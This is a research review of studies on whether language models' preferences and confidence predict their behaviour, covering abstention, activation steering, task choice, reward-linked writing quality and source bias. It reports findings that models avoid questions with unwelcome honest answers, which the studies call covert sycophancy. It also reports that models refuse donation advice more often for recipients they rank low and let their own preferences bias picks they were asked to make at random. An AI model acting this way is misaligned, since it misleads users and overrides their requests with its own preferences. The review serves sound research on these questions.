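| Model | Picks the better step directly | Strictly monotone curves | Curves with a significant trend | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% | .854 |
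| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% | .943 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% | .933 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% | .954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% | .913 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% | .939 |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% | .942 |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% | .952 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% | .942 |
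| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% | .961 |

Reasoning raised the share of monotone curves in five of the six models tested with and without it. The exception was GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, slightly beat GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. This evidence is weak because the study included several sizes of only one model family, and the smaller models in that family may have learned from the larger ones.

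### Why the two monotonicity results differ

A score of 1.000 for portfolios and one of 41.3% for ladders look irreconcilable, but they measure different things. Buchanan and Foster put a better portfolio directly against a worse one. The closest equivalent for ladders is the first column of the table, where the model chooses between two steps of the same ladder. GPT-5.4 picked the better step 99.0% of the time. (This flatters the models somewhat, because Ajayi and colleagues had used a related model, GPT-5.5, to discard ladders whose order it didn't recover.)

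The strict test compares the steps only through an outside statement, so it is closer to a test of transitivity. A model fails if it makes even one reversal along the curve, such as preferring step 5 to step 4 and step 4 to a kayak, but the kayak to step 5. If each of the six moves up the ladder went the right way 86% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of curves would pass. For 58.6% of curves to pass, each move would have to go the right way about 91% of the time. Reversals in real curves are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a modest error rate per step can produce a low score.

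The material also differs, because a model needs only two pairs of numbers to compare portfolios, whereas a ladder describes degrees of quality in prose. Models seem to order numbers very reliably. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving different numbers of people of the same religion or country. The rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged .9998. But a fitted scale combines thousands of choices, so it can be almost perfectly ordered even when some individual curves contain reversals. To separate the effect of numbers from that of the test, a study would have to apply the strict measure to ladders of quantities, but Ajayi and colleagues excluded statements that varied only in quantity.

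### Does the strict test only pick up noise?

A drop in win rate from .50 to .48 fails a curve, just as a drop from 1 to 0 does. To address this, Ajayi and colleagues also report less strict measures. Isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction, explained 93% of the variation in the win rates, averaged over 16 model configurations. A trend test found a statistically significant trend in 77% of the curves. They also predicted held-out choices from the step of the ladder and which outside statement was used. The AUROC was .918, compared with .664 after they shuffled the steps.

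The models clearly respond to the quality of the option, and their curves mostly move in an orderly way. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models show a real preference signal but not a coherent ordering. The softer measures support the claim of a real signal more firmly than the claim that the ordering is incoherent, because they can't show whether the remaining reversals are large or trivial. The most direct check would be to count only the reversals too large to be sampling noise. They define such a count but report no results for it.

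Sampling noise should be small, at least without reasoning, because all the trials used temperature 0. The ten repeats of a prompt will nearly always give the same letter, so most win rates are close to 0, .5 or 1. But temperature 0 also magnifies small differences. If one step is .1 above the outside statement in log-odds and the next step is .1 below it, the model's probabilities of choosing them are .52 and .48, but the recorded choices can flip completely. Some reversals may therefore be near-ties that look like firm contradictions. Token probabilities would distinguish the two, where they are available.

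The ladders are another source of false failures. Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each step was a clean improvement. Only 9 of the 146 candidate ladders passed at all six steps, and the researchers kept the inconclusive ones. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that the check didn't clearly confirm. These unconfirmed steps also make it harder to draw conclusions about subject areas. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, which Ajayi and colleagues link to disagreement in the training text, but religion has only one ladder and personal freedom has three.

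The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes it. A flat curve is correct if an outside statement is far better than every step of a ladder, but a model whose choices don't depend on the option's quality would also produce one. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves are monotone but only 58.0% have a significant trend, so at least 22% pass without a detectable trend. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of monotone curves and lowered the share with a trend, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from flatter curves.

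GPT-5.4 without reasoning shows the opposite pattern. At least 36% of its curves have a significant trend and still contain a reversal. The evidence suggests that the model prefers better versions of an option. This preference is reliable in direct comparisons and noticeable in indirect ones, but too uneven to predict every choice against a new alternative.

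## Whether the scores and choices predict what a model does

A model could rank options consistently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. The evidence of an effect on behaviour is more direct for confidence than for preferences, because the evidence on confidence comes from the option probabilities themselves.

### Confidence and declining to answer

In their abstention test, Plaut and colleagues themselves decided which doubtful answers to discard. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their own confidence to decide when not to answer. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and had another model write three wrong options for each, one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For a question about who won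 an engineering award in 2010, for example, the options are three people's names and "Golden Gate".

In the first phase, the models chose among the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on 1,000 other questions. On a question with two options, this would turn 99% into about 75%, because dividing log-odds of 4.6 by 4.1 gives 1.12. The rescaled confidence had a calibration error of .046 and an AUROC of .90.

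The second phase added a fifth option, not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one) and that it was better to be safe. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. For every 0.1 increase in its first-phase confidence, it declined about 12 percentage points less often. The first phase had no option to decline, so that confidence can't simply be a measure of the decision to decline.

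Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. This figure is less certain than the overall relationship between confidence and answering. The published coefficients give roughly 77% for the regression with all the control variables, but 56% (2.746/4.871) for the one with confidence alone. The slope, which measures how strongly the choice depends on confidence, is similar in both.

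The control variables, meant to rule out other explanations, included how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. But some of the controls were crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which were all scored zero, and the summary of the wording kept only 23% of the original variation.

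GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence, if the AUROC of .90 is right. Had it declined the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident, about 94% of its remaining answers would have been right, assuming bell-shaped distributions of scores for right and wrong answers. The actual figure was 69.1%, not much above the 63.7% it got when it answered every question. Confidence may be only one of several influences on the decision to answer, or the AUROC may have been lower on the test questions than on those used to fit the temperature. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of .81 in one analysis and .62 in another.

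### Changing the confidence from inside

In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it had strongly favoured its answer over declining, and 25 on which it had barely favoured it. They recorded the model's activity at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first. They then added this difference to the activity or subtracted it while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

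Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without any intervention. At the strongest settings, shifting its internal activity just before the answer in the low-confidence direction raised this to 66.5%, and shifting it in the other direction lowered it to 7.0%. An effect this large shows that this activity helps control whether Gemma answers.

Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how confidence translates into declining. Their measure of the shift is

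change in the best answer's probability − change in the probability of declining

This measure partly restates the outcome, because Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability and so declined exactly when declining was more probable than the best answer. Anything that makes the model decline must therefore lower the best answer's probability relative to that of declining, whether or not the model's confidence in the answer changes.

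A calculation with Gemma's average probabilities shows the problem. Without the intervention, the best answer had .37 and declining had .25, which leaves .38 for the other three answers. If an intervention multiplied the odds of declining against every answer by 2.5 and had no other effect, the best answer would have .27 and declining would have .45. The measure would fall by .31, and the analysis would attribute the fall to lost confidence. But the best answer would still have 49% of the probability on the four answers, because their probabilities relative to each other wouldn't have changed.

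The direction they added has the same ambiguity, since they also chose the two groups of questions by the gap between answering and declining. It probably does reflect some confidence, because the best of the four answers had roughly 73% of the probability given to those answers in the first group and 40% in the second. But the probability of declining also differed, at 12% in the first group and 27% in the second, so the direction may combine confidence that an answer is right with a tendency to choose option 5, which is to decline.

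Renormalising over the four answers would give a cleaner measure of the shift, and Kumaran and colleagues do this when they compare the first two phases. One could also add the same direction on the first-phase prompts, where the model can't decline, and check whether the answer's probability changes. The 59.5-point swing is strong evidence that adding the direction changes whether the model declines, but without these checks the 67.1% is weak evidence that it does so by changing the model's confidence.

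### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and to answer only if it was above a given threshold. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Both the threshold and the confidence from the first phase affected GPT-4o's decisions, to about the same degree. Its even point followed the formula

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

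with both in per cent. A model that followed the instruction literally, and whose confidence matched the researchers' measure, would have an even point of 80% at a confidence of 80%. GPT-4o's was about 46%, so it often declined when it should have answered. At a confidence of 54%, the formula gives an even point close to zero, where the instruction calls for an answer to practically every question.

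With the original prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Confidence predicted declining in all four remaining models (GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen). Because of these choices, that result applies to models that decline reasonably often, with a prompt that gets them to do so.

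### A second source of doubt

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer from the first phase and asked it to choose a phrase for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than the option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and correlated with it only at about .3 to .4. Yet each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. This held in all four models, both when they could abstain freely and when they were told to apply a confidence threshold.

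So the option probability misses something that affects the model's behaviour. Some of the missing information may be in Gemma's internal activity. A linear formula could use the activity just before the answer to predict 58% of the variation in the rescaled option probability and 39% in stated confidence. Most of what it predicted about each measure was not available from the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. The results fit this conclusion well, but they don't show that the model uses the information that can be read from its activity.

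The scale of the probability also affected how well it predicted declining. For GPT-4o, the rescaled confidence explained 15.3% of the variation, compared with 6.3% for the raw probability. When most raw probabilities are close to 1, a regression can make little use of the differences between them.

The models gave all of these answers as single tokens, without reasoning first. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final letter is often close to 1 however uncertain the model was, so that probability may not predict as well whether the model declines.

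### Choosing a task and then doing it

Among studies of preferences, the experiments of Wang and colleagues link choice to action most closely, because the model has to carry out the task it chooses. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten developers, and each model named its choice on the first line of its reply before starting work.

In one of the three experiments, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In another, they chose between two questions in the style of Quora, a question-and-answer website. In the third, they chose between two tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from real occupations.

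The researchers sampled the choices at temperature 1 and fitted the position bias separately from the preferences. In the usual form of their model, the chance of choosing the first option is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ − β₂ + α)))

where β₁ and β₂ are the scores of the two options and α is the pull of the first place. This removes the pull on the log-odds scale. But each model gets only one α, and Buchanan and Foster found that the pull can be much stronger between options that a model values equally. Six of the 20 models had a pull strong enough to turn an even choice between Quora questions into roughly 76 to 24 or more.

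The clearest preference was for what Wang and colleagues call leisure. They let the models write about any topic, had a model work out questions that would produce similar texts, and offered those questions alongside real ones from Quora. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. All 20 models disfavoured requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments. Among the occupational tasks, the models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate.

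They also estimated the effect of particular features of a question, with the other features held constant. The effects are in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

| Feature of the question | Effect | Implied chance against an otherwise equal question |
|---|---|---|
| A reply could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| A reply carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
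| An honest reply would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy when a model avoids unwelcome truths, since a model can spare someone's feelings by answering a different question. This interpretation depends on labels that the models themselves produced, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Questions with unwelcome answers may also differ from other questions in ways that the 15 labelled features don't capture.

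The leisure result has a similar weakness. The leisure questions were synthetic, while the questions they were compared with came from people, and the same study finds that models prefer well-written questions. Some of the preference for abstract reflection could therefore be a preference for text that resembles a model's own. Comparing the leisure questions with synthetic questions on practical subjects would separate the two preferences.

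### Is the work a cost to the model?

In the experiment on task length, the models chose between shorter and longer versions of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or sorting 40. Three task types were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models.

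Wang and colleagues rely on the required work to make a model's choices reflect its real preferences, but this works only if the model prefers to avoid the work. The main evidence that models do is that they choose the shorter list, and whether that choice reflects a real preference is what the required work was meant to establish.

The creative tasks are some evidence against token-saving as the explanation, because a model that chose only to save tokens would treat both kinds of task alike. But a model could also choose the short list because training has made it favour tasks that it is likely to complete correctly. Converting 160 temperatures gives it many chances to make a mistake that anyone can check, while no metaphor is wrong in that way. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post by one of the researchers behind a rival study, raises a related possibility in reply to a reader, that a model's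 report of how much it likes a task may itself be a prediction of how well it will do.

To find out whether the work matters, one could offer the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the task. If the choices came out the same, the work would not be what makes them honest. (In the occupational experiment, the models did only the beginning of the task, since the researchers stopped each reply after 300 tokens. The models didn't know this when they chose.)

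When a model does the task it chooses, the choice affects the person asking. Someone who offers it two questions gets an answer to only one, so a model that consistently avoided unwelcome truths would affect what people learn, even if answering is no burden to the model.

### Preferred rewards and better work

Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a link between preferences and effort. Seven models made forced choices over political policies and over numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to some of these choices, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the rest.

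They then used the same outcomes as rewards. In one task, they asked the model to enter an essay competition and promised that, if its essay won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the rewards. The other tasks were summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

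The same setup also tested other ways of changing the quality of the work:

| What the researchers compared | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred reward against less preferred reward | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for preferred rewards runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. They had no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort had a clear effect in 25. The null result therefore doesn't come from models already doing their best on these tasks, or from judges who couldn't recognise better work.

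The judges declared a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred rewards, and called the rest ties. Even at the top of the interval, the preferred reward would have won only about 3 more comparisons than it lost out of every 100, including ties. A small effect could still exist, but it would make little practical difference.

Zhou and Ackerman also compared rewards with a competition that had no stated outcome. More valued rewards did not produce better texts than this baseline, even when the reward was saving 1,000 people. The choice of rewards therefore does not seem to explain the result, although in three of the four domains even the less preferred outcome saves a life, which would give a model a reason to try hard for both. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

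A bigger worry is that the models may not have taken the reward seriously. The prompt told them to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the sponsor or the funding, which might have led them to ignore the reward. Readers of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also suggested that models could tell the competition was fake. But harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did lower essay quality, and the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion.

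This shows that the models processed the outcome, but not that they believed it was real. One of the harmful outcomes was funding for bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. Training teaches models to avoid helping with such things, so a model might write less well for that cause even if it treated the competition as fiction.

The one hint of an effect was in the tenth of comparisons with the largest difference in utility, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this came entirely from the political policies, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low but no better for those they ranked high. If so, strong dislike may make a model's work worse.

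### Preferences without incentives

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences motivate people. One reply is that a preference need not act as an incentive. A translator may care much more about one client's cause than another's and still translate equally well for both, out of professional habit. But the translator would reveal the preference if asked which cause should receive a donation.

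Chat training gives models a similar habit, since it reinforces good work whatever the work is for. The general pressure to be helpful could be so strong that the offered reward makes no difference. The plea for effort doesn't contradict this, because it is an instruction, and training most directly reinforces following instructions. The 76.8% result shows that the models could write better texts, but not that they had been holding back because they lacked a reason to try.

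If this reply is right, and a model's ranking of outcomes affects what it picks but not how hard it works, then the ranking is a disposition to choose, not a goal the model pursues by whatever means are available. People who worry about models with unintended values mostly worry about goals. The null result is therefore reassuring about hidden effort or sabotage on ordinary writing tasks, but it is little evidence about situations where the model has a choice to make.

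### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed leading commercial models compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rank correlation between the models' preferences and their advice was between .94 and .98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation between their preferences and the amounts they gave was between .80 and .91.

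These correlations are almost too high to count as a test of behaviour. Slama and colleagues also measured the same preferences by asking for a complete ranking, which correlated with the first measurement at .91 to .92. The pairwise advice agreed with the first measurement at least as closely. For a model, being asked which recipient it prefers may be nearly the same as being asked which one the user should support. The result still matters to users, who didn't ask for the model's own ranking. In a later version of the study, the models advised simulated users whose priorities matched or opposed the model's preferences, and all five models again gave advice in line with their own preferences.

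Refusals are a more independent measure. The researchers counted how often they had to repeat a request for donation advice before a model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients that ranked lower in their preferences, with rank correlations from .57 to .83. But a recipient's controversy might cause both the low rank and the refusals. The study didn't vary preference or controversy independently, so it can't separate their effects.

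The models' preferences had little or no effect on the quality of their work. In one test, models answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and each right answer supposedly earned money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. In the model with the strongest correlation between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, such as finding information on the web and solving security puzzles.

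This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but it is weaker evidence. The harder tasks involved only ten recipients per model, and the researchers say they could have missed a small effect. Extra effort may also make no difference to results on these tasks. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strongly worded plea for effort didn't improve scores on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, which is why Zhou and Ackerman switched to writing tasks.

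### When the model has something to decide

A model's preferences can affect its decision even when the user asks it to leave them out. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on plans and asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity correlated with how often it picked that activity (r = .82).

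The correlation fell to .53 when GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time, which it could have used as a source of randomness. It often looked at the time first and only then decided which digits would mean which activity. The correlation was .14 when it had a tool that flipped a coin. Two Claude models showed no reliable bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, and the models' own preferences usually explained the picks better. But the two sets of ratings were too similar for the researchers to rule out this possibility.

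They also found a possible effect on effort, which makes the results on writing quality harder to generalise. They told models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model stopped. The average number of attempts correlated with the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients per model, the Gemini result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.1 to .8, though the Claude result is less uncertain.

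Persistence may be easier to influence than quality because it involves a decision. After each error, the model has to choose between trying again and reporting back to the user, and either is a reasonable way to help. A model writing an essay has no similar point where it can stop and still have done its job. This is only a guess, but one could test it by offering models rewards they value differently and letting them decide how many drafts to write.

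*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that search for items such as products, hotels and academic papers on a user's behalf. All of them favoured some websites or services over others. When an item from a favoured source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, the models still chose it about two-thirds of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured source, they almost never chose it.

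Hiding the source weakened this preference, and relabelling an item with a favoured source made models choose it more often. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between a ranking and refusals, because the researchers changed the label themselves. The source may still be a proxy for something else, such as how reliable its information is likely to be. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced the preference, which fits this explanation.

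A preference that a model shows in one kind of decision doesn't always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares choices in dedicated preference questions with choices in strategic games. Without an assigned persona, the models seemed to give more weight to others and the environment in the questions than in the games. When playing, they favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers implied. Choices in one game were useful for predicting choices in another. A developer who wants to know how a model will act in negotiations will therefore probably learn more from a trial negotiation than from a questionnaire.

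### Which studies read the probabilities

Of the main studies of behaviour, only the one on confidence used option probabilities:

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Behaviour they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Option probabilities and stated confidence | Declining to answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices sampled at temperature 1 | Doing the chosen task in the same reply |
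| Slama and colleagues | Choices sampled at temperature 1 | Advice, refusals and accuracy |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices at temperature 0 | Quality of writing |
| Betley and colleagues | Ratings from 0 to 100 | "Random" picks and persistence |

Choices sampled at temperature 1 work as a rough substitute for option probabilities, especially when a study fits its ranking to thousands of them. Choices at temperature 0 lose more information, because a near-tie and a firm preference produce the same choice. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities therefore mostly reflect which outcomes the model chose over which others, not how strongly it favoured the winner in any one comparison. They found no reliable tendency for larger utility differences to produce better writing, but this doesn't test whether a larger log-odds gap would.

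To run that test, a researcher would need to measure the log-odds gap between two outcomes in one conversation, with the options in both orders, and the model's advice, persistence or writing in another. This is feasible because Zhou and Ackerman's seven models include some whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B.
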